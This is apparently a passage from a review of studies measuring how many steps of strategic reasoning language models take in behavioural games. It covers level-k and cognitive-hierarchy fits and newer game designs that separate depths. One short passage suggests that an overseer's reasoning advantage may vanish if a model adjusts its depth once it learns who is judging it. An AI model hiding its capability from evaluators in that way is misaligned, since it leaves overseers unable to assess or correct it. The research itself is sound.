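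Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, makes the fullest case for this view. Teo tested six models from one family, Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models have similar training, so differences between them should mostly reflect size. Teo ran each model at five temperature settings, which control how random the answers are, and at two degrees of numerical compression. Teo also tested versions of each model with and without training to follow instructions, and used three descriptions of the game (neutral, cooperative and competitive). This gave 360 combinations in total.

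### One answer for each size of model

Teo first used a beauty contest in which 18 players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. Each model's guesses clustered around one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses spread over several levels of reasoning. Raising the temperature widened the clusters but did not create new ones. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. Teo concludes that a sample of people is a mixture of shallow and deep reasoners, while repeated runs of one model are a single reasoner plus noise.

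Teo also argues that size determines the level, because larger models guessed lower numbers. The evidence for this is weak. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.91 under heavy compression, 44.51 under lighter compression and 39.16 with none, so compression alone could move it from near the equilibrium almost to level 0. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44, which is between level 0 and level 1 and too high for the trend. The other four models' guesses decrease as size increases at three of the five temperatures. Four results would fall in a given order by chance one time in 24, which is Teo's p-value of 0.042.

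The number 44.44 is also two thirds of two thirds of 100. A player who started from 100 instead of 50 would reach it in two steps, so the largest model may have reasoned further than the standard anchor implies.

Teo's second game was a public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens each in every round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens but the contributor gets back only 0.4. Teo told the models what the other three would contribute on average and measured how much more a model gave for each extra token from the others. The increase was 0.12 to 0.23 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.25 to 0.34 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.47 to 0.70 for the 32-billion-parameter model. For people who cooperate conditionally, it is 0.5 to 0.7.

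Size clearly has an effect here, but probably not on depth. A player who cares only about tokens earns the most in a single round by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so the level-k model predicts a contribution of zero at every level above 0. Teo measured something closer to reciprocity.

### Play that does not change between rounds

The public goods game lasted ten rounds, and the players saw each other's contributions after every round. People usually give about half their tokens at first and less later. In the Swiss sample that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on model size. Contributions fell in a few combinations, all of them with the 3-billion model under the competitive description, but by at most 0.63 tokens a round.

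Teo takes this as evidence that the models do not update their beliefs between rounds. But each group was four copies of the same model with the same settings, which could keep contributions flat even if the models responded to every round. Suppose a model always gives 5 tokens plus half of what the others gave on average. Four copies that start at 10 will stay at 10, because 5 plus half of 10 is 10. Human groups mix generous players with free riders, who give the others a reason to cut back.

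The evidence from the end of the game is better. Teo compared a game of ten rounds with one that had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round. The instruction-trained 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended game, which makes sense if generosity now encourages others to be generous later. That reason disappears in the last round, yet when the prompt announced the final round, the model kept giving its usual amount at four of the five temperatures. Teo infers that the model retrieves a way of playing that its training associates with a type of game, such as "open-ended" or "finite", and does not work out what to do in the current round.

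A version of the game with punishment supports the same conclusion. Players could pay one token to take three from another player. People who are punished often retaliate, but the correlation between punishment received in one round and given in the next was close to zero at every model size.

These results may not extend to larger models. The smaller Qwen models did not respond to the open-ended game, so the evidence for retrieval by type comes mainly from one model. Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which capable models did stop cooperating in the last round. Teo accepts that this kind of reasoning may appear above 32 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

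### Estimates for larger models

Kader and Lee tested larger models in three games: the beauty contest, the 11-20 game and a two-player guessing game. In the guessing game, each player has a range of allowed numbers and a personal multiplier, and tries to guess the other player's number times that multiplier. Suppose one player may guess from 100 to 900 with a multiplier of 0.5, and the other from 100 to 500 with a multiplier of 1.5. If level-0 players guess the middle of their range, the first player's guesses from level 0 to level 5 are 500, 150, 250, 112.5, 187.5 and 100, so each of these levels gives a different guess. Each model played 16 such games in a row without feedback.

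Kader and Lee's first version, from December 2024, compared OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, with five standard models. The October 2025 revision dropped the three weakest and added two reasoning models and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table gives the estimated average number of steps, τ, for the three models that appear in both versions. The last column is from the revision, and the others are from the first version.

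| Player | Beauty contest, 2/3 | Beauty contest, 1/2 | Beauty contest, 4/3 | Guessing game | 11-20 variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | not estimated | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.38 | 2.99 | 0.80 | 2.84 | 1.60 |
| People | 1.30 | – | – | just under 2 | 2.45 |

The human figure of 1.30 is Camerer and colleagues' median for beauty contests, some of which had targets other than two thirds. In the 11-20 variant, a request of 20 pays 20 and every other request pays 17, so undercutting by several steps sacrifices no more than undercutting by one. Of the two reasoning models that Kader and Lee added, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.64 in this game and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 1.89, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.

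A τ of 4.38 is less extreme than it looks, because a step-4 player in a cognitive hierarchy with that average guesses about 16, close to the level-3 guess of 14.8 in the level-k model. None of the language models' answers in the standard beauty contest matched the equilibrium.

The estimated shares of levels show how each average arose. In the standard beauty contest, GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant, the two weakest models in the first version, guessed more or less at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly played level 2, varying so little that the confidence interval for its τ had zero width. GPT-4 and o1-preview mixed levels more as people do. In the guessing game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly played levels 0 and 1, while o1-preview often chose the equilibrium. In the standard 11-20 game, GPT-4 usually asked for 20, the level-0 request, while people mainly played levels 2 and 3. Claude 2 often asked for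 17, the level-3 request, but its τ was 0 because most of its other answers were random or at levels 0 and 1, a split that a single τ can't capture.

The table gives the fixed-depth view some support, since o1-preview ranks first of the three models in every column. Kader and Lee also found that changing the temperature had little effect on depth. But the models' ranking is much more stable than their levels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level falls from 2.87 to 1.50 when the target changes from two thirds of the average to half, although the type of game and the reasoning it requires stay the same. If the model retrieved a level for each type of game, its level should not have changed.

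The collapse at 4/3 is harder to interpret. Kader and Lee suggest that the models' training texts mostly describe versions of the game in which the guesses go down. But they note that a 1998 experiment with people also produced a τ of 0 for a target of 1.3, so the zeros may be due as much to the estimation as to the models.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tried to separate depth from the effects of the game. They played 13 games with 22 models, 30 times each. In their statistical model, a player at step k chooses an action with a probability proportional to

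exp(γ × k × expected payoff)

Players who take more steps therefore choose the better action more reliably. The parameter γ describes how strongly the game's context makes players respond to payoffs, and τ is again the average number of steps. If the separation worked and each model had one depth, a model's τ would be about the same in every game.

The estimates vary widely between games. The τ of o1-preview was 4.74 in a competitive game and 0.07 in a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a high punishment. It varied even within one type of game, at 2.80, 0.63 and 1.32 in three versions of a cooperation game. Some models were steadier. The τ of o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, stayed between 3.55 and 4.23 in those three versions.

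Part of this variation probably comes from the method. When a game has only two actions, 30 plays give a single frequency, which isn't enough to estimate both τ and γ reliably. A model that prefers to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma will also get a low τ however deeply it reasons, just as an honest sender gets level 0 in a game of lying.

The results also count against Teo's claim about size. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had a lower τ than the 8-billion-parameter version in eight of the 13 games. Reasoning training seems to matter more, since the reasoning models o1-preview, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in most games. However, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that reasoning models solve games with a clear mathematical answer but struggle when they have to infer what the other player is thinking.

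In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) report evidence that seems more favourable to this view. They paired six standard models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, in 15 two-player games of 30 rounds. For each model, they estimated the shares of levels 0 to 3, where level 0 chooses at random, and defined depth as the average level. Under the level-k model, depths ranged from 0.66 to 1.13. Each model's depth hardly varied between opponents, with a variance of at most 0.012.

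However, the basic prompt contained only the payoffs and the round number, not the opponent's identity or past moves. Each model therefore received the same prompts against every opponent, so its depth could differ between opponents only by chance.

In *CHBench*, a model's depth is stable only while the information in the prompt stays the same. When Liu and colleagues added the results of earlier rounds to the prompt, average depth rose for all six models. DeepSeek's rose from 0.66 to 1.46 and GPT-4o's from 1.10 to 1.18. The variance across opponents stayed below 0.1, but DeepSeek's was about nine times as large as before. A short conversation with an adviser, played by another copy of the same model, lowered depth for five of the six.

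These estimates are old, since the newest model in the four studies is Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and most of the others date from 2024 or earlier. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) has the most recent measurements. It tests four models up to depth 10, using games in which each depth leads to a different action. The wider range helps because a test that stops at level 3 or 4 gives all deeper models the same score, which could look like a fixed depth.

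### Ten rounds with feedback

Kader and Lee's results from a repeated beauty contest conflict with Teo's other claim, that models do not update between rounds. Eleven copies of a model played ten rounds and learned the average and the target after each one. With a target of two thirds of the average, every model except GPT-3.5 lowered its guesses, and all of those except Claude Instant were close to the equilibrium of 0 by the tenth round. With a target of 4/3 of the average, only GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview reached the equilibrium of 100. The reasoning model, o1-preview, started closest to the equilibrium and converged fastest.

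The models clearly used the feedback, but like Nagel's students, they may have only lowered their starting point each round without reasoning more deeply. A model that always takes one step from the previous average guesses below 1 by the tenth round, and a model that always takes two steps does so by the fifth. A fixed depth with an updated starting point therefore predicts both that guesses converge and that a deeper model's guesses converge faster.

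Kader and Lee's result is strong evidence against fixed beliefs, at least when a model receives simple numerical feedback, but it doesn't show whether the number of steps is fixed.

### A fixed capacity or a fixed default

A model that takes the same number of steps every time may still be able to take more. Its depth could be a fixed capacity, which is the most steps it can work through, or a fixed default, which is the number it takes when the prompt gives it no reason to take more or fewer. Both produce the same stable results in a test that never changes the opponent.

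A model may also make the same choice each time because its belief about the other players stays the same. Kader and Lee told the models to act as human decision makers and said that the other players were human. A model that expects people to average about 37 should guess about 25 every time. A standard fit would place it near level 2, whether it was capable of two steps of reasoning or twenty. Every prompt described the same opponents, so the model had no reason to change its forecast. Teo's prompt for the beauty contest said only that there were 18 players.

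There is some evidence that a model can reason more deeply than it does in play. In preliminary questions, Kader and Lee told each model what the opponents had chosen and asked 25 times for the best reply. In the 11-20 game, every model answered correctly and consistently. GPT-4 could therefore calculate a best response, yet it usually asked for 20 when it had to predict the other player's request itself. The questions supplied the opponent's choice, so they show only that GPT-4 could take one step of reasoning.

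Other low scores do look like limits on ability. A model that can't find the best reply to numbers it has been given is unlikely to be capable of deeper reasoning. In the first version of the guessing game, four of the six models never gave a correct best reply. GPT-4 was one of them, so it has no estimate in the table. In the standard beauty contest, GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable reply only 8 percent of the time.

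Prompts can also change the number of steps a model appears to take. When Jia and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step, its τ rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in a competitive game but fell from 3.39 to 0.27 in a cooperation game. Even if these estimates are noisy, such large changes are hard to reconcile with a single fixed depth. The rise suggests that the ordinary prompt did not elicit the model's full ability.

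An overseer who can take three steps of strategic reasoning has a lasting advantage over a model that can take only two. But if two steps are only the model's default, the advantage may disappear when the model learns who is judging it.

Some later experiments try to distinguish a model's limit from its default by changing the description of the opponent. Suppose a model plays level 1 against a novice and level 2 against an average player, but stays at level 2 against experts whom the prompt describes as playing level 4. That would suggest a limit at level 2, provided the model treated the description as accurate. If it moved to level 5 against the experts, the earlier level 2 result would have measured only its default.

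## The view that models adjust their depth to the opponent

On this view, a model's usual depth of reasoning is only a default. A capable model can take many steps of reasoning and adjusts the number based on information about its opponent, so it should reason more deeply against a strong opponent than against a weak one. That information may come from a description in the prompt or from the opponent's past moves. Past moves are a harder test because the model has to infer the opponent's depth from them.

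### Opponents described in words

People change their guesses when they learn who else is playing. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) cites an experiment by Agranov and colleagues in which players of the beauty contest chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) looked for the same response in language models. They took 16 beauty contests that other researchers had run with people, described each group of opponents to five models, and asked each model for 50 guesses per contest, without feedback. They also tried five sizes of Meta's Llama. The table gives average guesses in four contests where the target was two thirds of the average. The last two columns concern people with low and high scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz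 whose obvious answers are wrong.

| Model | First-year students | Academic conference audience | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.56 | 15.34 | 27.88 | 8.48 |
| GPT-4o | 26.10 | 20.52 | 30.44 | 8.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.74 | 21.58 | 23.86 | 19.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.32 | 7.38 | 24.92 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.94 | 0.72 | 23.10 | 0.46 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 49.78 | 63.64 | 47.41 | 49.50 |
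| Llama, 3 billion | 43.26 | 44.50 | 35.79 | 39.40 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 43.37 | 55.86 | 43.28 | 44.03 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 35.52 | 33.10 | 34.96 | 30.30 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 29.36 | 11.59 | 32.10 | 9.66 |

All five main models guessed lower against the abler group in both comparisons, though GPT-4o mini barely changed its guesses. The three smallest Llama models guessed higher against abler opponents, which is the wrong direction. The 70-billion-parameter version lowered its guesses slightly, and the largest lowered them by 18 and 22 points. This difference by size may explain why Teo found no sign of adjustment, since Teo's largest model had 32 billion parameters and models of that size may have only one way to play.

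The models clearly respond to the description of their opponents, but it is less clear why. The prompt also told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and shared their skills, knowledge and intelligence. A model could therefore guess lower against a conference audience because it expects its opponents to reason more deeply, or because it is playing an expert. Roles do affect play. In *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) gave two Claude models the profile of a student or an expert in two-player guessing games. The amount of detail in the profile significantly affected how closely the models' levels of reasoning matched people's.

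Two of the contests that Alekseenko and colleagues used had only two players. In these, 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does, so the opponent's skill should not have mattered. All five models still guessed lower against the conference audience than against the students. Gemini 2.5 Flash's guess, for example, fell from 22.58 to 5.54. None of the models' explanations showed that 0 is always the best choice. So at least part of the adjustment seems to come from a loose association between clever people and low numbers.

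In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) asked 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to play the two-thirds game without giving them a human role. Each model played 50 times against humans, 50 times against other AI models and 50 times against "AI models like you". Twenty-one of them guessed significantly lower against AIs. Among these, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. A guess of 20 is the best response to an average of 30, which is a sensible forecast of human play because it lies between the averages of Nagel's students and of the newspaper readers. Changing one phrase in the prompt moved the same models most or all of the way to the equilibrium, which a fixed depth does not easily explain. The phrase contains no information about how AIs play, so the models must have supplied that belief themselves.

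Kim interprets the pattern as self-awareness, partly because guesses fell further against "AI models like you", but that extra fall averaged only 1.15 points. A belief that AIs play the textbook strategy would explain the large difference without self-awareness. The seven models that didn't show the pattern were mostly older or smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median guess was 50 against every opponent, and GPT-4.1 nano's was 0.

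### Learning about an opponent from play

A description of the opponent gives the model a ready-made stereotype. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* therefore also tests models on opponents whose past actions are the only clue to their depth. The largest experiment on adjustment uses only such opponents.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared 2,099 model agents with 251 people in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. Mentalization means inferring what others believe and intend. Each agent was a separate run of one of only four models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both the agents and the people played against algorithms of known depth, but the people thought they were facing another person.

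The first game was an inspection game of 150 rounds. The participant was an employee who chose to work or shirk, and the algorithm was an employer who chose whether to inspect. The employee earned 50 for working when the employer inspected or for shirking when it did not, and nothing otherwise, so tossing a coin would earn 25 a round on average. The employer played at level 2. It tracked how often the employee worked and allowed for how its own inspections would affect the employee's next choice.

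Sohail and colleagues then asked which of three learning rules best predicted each group's choices. The rules are easiest to compare after a single round. Suppose the employee has just worked and the employer has just inspected.

An employee who learns from reward alone, without considering the employer, keeps a running value for each action and moves it towards the latest payoff. Working has just brought a reward, so its value rises and the employee is more likely to work again.

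Under the second rule, fictitious play, the employee predicts the employer from its past choices. The employee holds an estimate q of the probability that the employer will not inspect, and corrects it after each round:

new q = q + η × (a − q)

Here a is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did, and η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.3, an inspection lowers q from 0.5 to 0.35. The employee now expects another inspection and so works.

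The third rule, influence play, adds the employee's own influence on the employer:

new q = q + η × (a − q) + κ × (w − e)

w is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if not, e is the employee's estimate of the probability the employer gave to the employee working, and κ is the weight on this second step of reasoning. The employer has just seen the employee work, so it has less reason to inspect next time. If e was 0.2 and κ is 0.3, the new term adds 0.24 and q rises to 0.59, so the employee shirks. When κ is zero, the rule is fictitious play again.

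Sohail and colleagues also included an employee who works at a fixed rate and does not learn. They ran three of the language models with two prompts, an ordinary one and one that asked the model to predict the employer's choice before each decision. They ran GPT-5, a reasoning model from August 2025, with only the ordinary prompt.

| Player | Average payoff | Rounds worked (%) | Best-fitting rule |
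|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 34 | influence play |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 34 | influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 5 | reward alone |
| GPT-4.1, asked to predict | 27.8 | 47 | influence play |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 1 | reward alone |
| DeepSeek, asked to predict | 25.1 | 40 | fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | – | fixed rate |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked to predict | 22.4 | 23 | influence play |

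GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did about as well as people, and every other group did significantly worse. Asking for a prediction raised the payoffs of all three models and moved each to a deeper rule. This supports the idea that the models had only been playing at their default depth under the ordinary prompt.

The names of the rules can mislead, though, because the best-fitting rule may still describe a model poorly. The reward rule was the best fit for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 under the ordinary prompt, but both models shirked almost every time, whereas Sohail and colleagues' simulations of the rule produced work in about 60 percent of rounds or more. Gemini fitted the deepest rule once it had to make predictions, but those predictions were worse than chance. The rule for GPT-5 reproduced its payoff and how often it worked, but not how often it switched between working and shirking (53 percent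 of the time, against 43 percent in the simulation).

This game had only one opponent, so it could reveal how deeply a player reasons but not whether the player adjusts.

### Three opponents in rock-paper-scissors

To test whether players adjust their depth to the opponent, Sohail and colleagues used rock-paper-scissors against three algorithms, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The level-0 algorithm followed the habits in its own past moves. The level-1 algorithm predicted the player's next move from the player's habits and chose the move that beats it. The level-2 algorithm assumed the player would predict and counter its moves in the same way, and chose the move that beats the player's counter. People played 40 rounds against each algorithm. Each run of GPT-5 or DeepSeek played 40 rounds against one algorithm, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z because language models tend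 to favour some of the usual names.

GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek against every opponent. It was also the only player whose score rose with the opponent's depth, by about 0.06 points a round for each extra level. People's scores fell by 0.03 points per level and DeepSeek's by 0.23, or by 0.12 when it had to predict the opponent's move first. Over 40 rounds, GPT-5 therefore scored 4 or 5 points more against the level-2 algorithm than against the level-0 one, while DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt scored almost 19 fewer.

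Sohail and colleagues used a statistical model called CHASE to test whether players had worked out their opponent's level. It assumes that a player starts each match considering every possible level equally likely. After each round, the player gives more weight to the levels that best predicted the opponent's move, then responds to the updated forecast. A player who adjusts correctly should end up one level above the opponent. By this measure, GPT-5 adjusted to all three algorithms. People and DeepSeek clearly adjusted only to level 0, had partial success against level 1, and failed against level 2.

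This is the best evidence so far that a language model can choose its depth from an opponent's behaviour, but it has several weaknesses. A simpler model called ToMk scored best on GPT-5's choices, ahead of CHASE, because it explained them about as well with three adjustable parameters instead of five. This result doesn't support a fixed depth, because ToMk also assumes that the player's confidence in each level changes during the match, though it updates that confidence by a rule of thumb instead of exact probabilities. But the account of what GPT-5 believed in each round comes from CHASE, and another model could give different details.

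The account also leaves out 45 percent of rounds. Sohail and colleagues counted a belief only if the player gave one level a probability above 50 percent, and in those rounds no level passed that threshold.

More seriously, correct adjustment had no significant correlation with the score. The correlation was 0.12 among GPT-5's runs, 0.16 among people and 0.18 among DeepSeek's runs. Runs of one model probably differ too little to produce a strong correlation, but people differ a great deal, and their correlation was also weak. GPT-5 may have won partly by spotting patterns in the last ten rounds, which its prompt listed. People had no such list and only three seconds to choose.

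Finally, each run of GPT-5 had only one opponent. For the fitting, Sohail and colleagues joined three runs, one against each algorithm, into a single artificial participant. This is legitimate because CHASE resets its beliefs for each new opponent. But with separate runs, nobody tested whether GPT-5 would notice if an opponent changed its depth halfway through.

The scores do not depend on any of this modelling. GPT-5 beat opponents that reasoned at three different depths and did best against the deepest, so whatever its method was, it was not just repeating one level of reasoning.

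### Depth set by instruction

Older work made models reason to a chosen depth by telling them how. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 in a beauty contest with five players, ten rounds and a target of 0.8 times the average. The method splits the reasoning into separate conversations with the model. At K = 1, the model sees the game and the earlier rounds, and picks a number. At K = 2, the program opens a new conversation for each opponent, gives the model that opponent's past choices and asks for the opponent's next number. It then passes these predictions to the conversation that makes the real choice. At K = 3, each simulated opponent also receives predictions about its own opponents before it chooses.

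Zhang and colleagues calculated depth by putting the average first-round guess into the level-k formula and solving for k. When GPT-4 was simply asked for a number, its depth was 0.25. It rose to 1.18 at K = 2 and to 1.89 at K = 3. Because a player at K = 1 does not think about the others, K = 2 and K = 3 correspond to levels 1 and 2 in the usual numbering, so the model's measured depths were close to the levels the program had set.

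The method accounts for only part of the rise from 0.25 to 1.89. GPT-4 reached 0.89 when simply told it was a game expert, and 1.25 when asked to think step by step, slightly more than it reached with the method at K = 2. The method also needed about eight times as much text per game as the plain request.

By the time Zhang and colleagues published *K-Level Reasoning* at a conference in April 2025, reasoning models already wrote out such steps without being asked. GPT-5 reached the second step in the inspection game without an outside program. *K-Level Reasoning* is now mostly of historical interest, but it showed early on that GPT-4 could reason more deeply than it did in its first answers.

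### Reasoning too deeply for the opponent

If a model can choose how deeply to reason about its opponent, it can also reason too deeply. Suppose an opponent plays rock out of habit. Paper would win, but a player who assumes the opponent foresees paper will expect scissors, play rock and only tie.

Zhang and colleagues found a hint of this. Against four opponents given the plain request, GPT-4 won 82 percent of rounds at K = 2 and 77 percent at K = 3. Against opponents at K = 2, it won 52 percent at K = 2 and 60 percent at K = 3. The researchers conclude that reasoning one level deeper than the opponent helps and that a second extra level may not. Each figure comes from about 100 rounds, so the gap between 82 and 77 percent could easily be chance. In a second game, an auction for scarce water, the extra level made no difference against the plain opponents.

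A player can also make this mistake in the beauty contest and still win. If four opponents all guess 47 and the target is 0.8 times the average, a fifth player wins with any guess from 20 to 46. The best response is level 1, but even a level-4 guess of about 20.5 wins. In other games, the same error leads to an immediate loss. In the prize game with two boxes, for example, a sender who wrongly expects suspicion tells the truth and loses the prize.

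HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models overestimate human opponents and often lose because they play "too smart". The claim is based on Alekseenko and colleagues' comparison of the models' guesses with the average guesses of the people in the original experiments. Most of the models' guesses were lower, but the winning number is also lower than the average, so a guess below the average may be exactly right.

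Comparing the models' guesses with the winning number is fairer. Four of the contests had 18 players and a known human average: Nagel's two, the one with first-year students and the one with a conference audience. Multiplying each human average by the target fraction gives winning numbers of about 13.5, 24.5, 19.5 and 12.7. Of the five models' 20 average guesses in these contests, 11 were below the winning number and nine were above it.

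The error depends on the model. Llama 4 Maverick guessed too low in all four contests. Against Nagel's students in the two-thirds game, it guessed 2.80, when 24.5 would have won. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' explanations, and it classified 487 of Llama's 800 answers as reasoning all the way to the equilibrium. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed too low in three of the four contests. GPT-4o guessed too high in three. Its guess of 26.10 against the first-year students would have been right if they had averaged 39, but they averaged 29, so it underestimated how far they would reason. Claude Sonnet 4 came within about a point of the winning number twice.

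Models may also overrate each other. If the 28 models in Kim's experiment had played together, with the guesses they typically made against AIs, their average would have been roughly 9 and the winning number about 6. The twelve or so that answered 0 had adjusted to imagined opponents who reasoned perfectly, and would have lost to anyone who guessed between 1 and 11.

Too much depth can hurt even when both players want the same thing. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on language models coordinate worse when they reason about each other to different depths, because one of them reads too much or too little into the other's behaviour. They built an agent that estimates its partner's depth from their earlier interactions and uses the estimate to predict the partner's next action, which improved coordination.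 Such an agent needs a good estimate of the other player, not greater depth, and it has little to base that estimate on when it first faces an opponent.

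## The view that the measured level belongs to the test

A fitted level may mostly describe the game, although the fixed-depth and adjustable-depth views both assume that it describes the model. In some games, players of different depths choose the same action. Other games are so well known that a model could repeat a published answer without reasoning about the other players. Economists designed these games for people, and even people often show a different level in each one.

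### Depths that a game cannot separate

Binchi Zhang and Atrisha Sarkar show in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that some games cannot measure depth. Their example is a simplified form of a negotiation game from *K-Level Reasoning*, in which two players divide a pool of items. The pool might hold six books and four hats, for instance. Both players claim a share at the same time. If the claims together fit within the pool, each player gets what they claimed, and otherwise neither gets anything.

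As long as every item is worth something to both players, the best response is to claim everything the other player leaves. If a level-0 player claims four books and one hat, a level-1 player claims the other two books and three hats. A level-2 player then claims four books and one hat again. Level 2 repeats level 0 whatever the first claim was. The prize game with two boxes fails for the same reason, since truth and lies alternate from level to level.

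Zhang and Sarkar turn this into a condition. Let a(0) be the level-0 action and a(k) the best response to a(k − 1). A game can distinguish depths up to K only if

a(j) ≠ a(k) whenever 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

If a game has a limited number of actions, the chain of actions must eventually repeat, so K is at most one less than the number of different actions in the chain. By this standard, lying about a value on a scale is a better test than lying about two boxes, because each level gives a different report until the exaggeration reaches the top of the scale.

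A game that meets the condition can still give a misleading measure of a model's level. In the original 11-20 game, a player at each level requests one less than a player at the level below. After one step, a model could reach any level by counting down, without working out what any player would do. Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed Ring 11-20, a game in which counting down gives the wrong answer.

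Five players sit in a ring. Each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that amount. A player gets a bonus of 10 for choosing a number exactly 3 below the left neighbour's, and a bonus of 3 for choosing a number exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. A level-k player believes that both neighbours are at level k − 1.

Level 0 chooses 20, the largest amount. Against two neighbours at 20, a choice of 17 pays 27, so level 1 chooses 17. Level 2 chooses 14, which pays 24, and level 3 chooses 11, which pays 21. Against neighbours at 11, the next step down would be 8, which pays only 18, while 20 pays 20. But 18 is 7 more than 11, so it earns the smaller bonus and pays 21. Level 4 therefore jumps up to 18. The full chain is

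| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 20 |

The choices at levels 0 to 9 are all different, and level 10 repeats the choice at level 0. A model that only subtracts 3 each time would answer 8 at level 4, but 8 is not the choice at any level.

### Ten depths in four games

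Zhang and Sarkar tested four models on Ring 11-20 and three other games. In their version of the 11-20 game, players ask for between 50 and 70, with a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent and 8 for asking for 1 less, so the published answers no longer apply. In the auction, both players bid from 0 to 10 and pay their bids, but only the higher bidder wins the prize of 12. If they tie, each gets 6. A player at each level bids one more than a player at the level below.

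In the demand game, two players each claim part of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the player with the smaller claim gets 80 percent of it and the other gets nothing. The claim falls by one per level, from 20 at level 0 to 11 at level 9, and a level 10 player claims 9.

The models faced opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct depth ranged from 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt stated the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level from them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 20 trials at each depth. The ring results exclude depth 10, where a choice of 20 could come from either level 0 or level 10.

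| Model | 11-20: stated | 11-20: inferred | Auction: stated | Auction: inferred | Demand: stated | Demand: inferred | Ring: stated | Ring: inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 | 14.0 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 41.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 | 90.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 14.0 | 88.0 | 2.5 | 71.1 | 65.6 |
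| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.5 | 80.5 | 91.0 | 18.0 | 86.5 | 0.5 | 86.7 | 55.0 |

When told the opponent's level, three of the models did well in every game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse, but at least 91 percent of its answers in each game were within one level of the correct answer. Beyond depth 4, it usually stopped one level short.

An early arithmetic error could have caused this by making every later step wrong. Zhang and Sarkar checked the chains of actions that the models wrote out, such as 70, 68, 66 for levels 0 to 2. Sonnet's individual best responses were correct, but its chains had too few steps.

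The wording of the prompt may explain the missing step. For opponents up to level 3, the prompt described how they think, with phrases such as "a deeply strategic thinker". From level 4 on, it instead gave the level number and included a note that level 0 plays naively. Sonnet's shortfall begins where the wording changes. A model that numbered the naive player 1 instead of 0 would make this mistake every time, even if it could reason as deeply as the task required. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of wording and depth.

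### Noisy opponents and correct answers

When the models had to infer the level, accuracy stayed high in the 11-20 game but collapsed in the auction and the demand game. Zhang and Sarkar's scoring probably explains most of the collapse, though they conclude that inferring depth from play is much harder for the models than reasoning about a stated level.

The opponents' past moves contained random errors. Zhang and Sarkar drew each move with a probability proportional to

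exp(λ × payoff)

where they rescaled the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, and a higher λ means fewer errors. The table uses their least noisy setting, λ = 10. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the best response to the action that the opponent's level prescribes. But a player who wants to earn the most should also allow for the errors.

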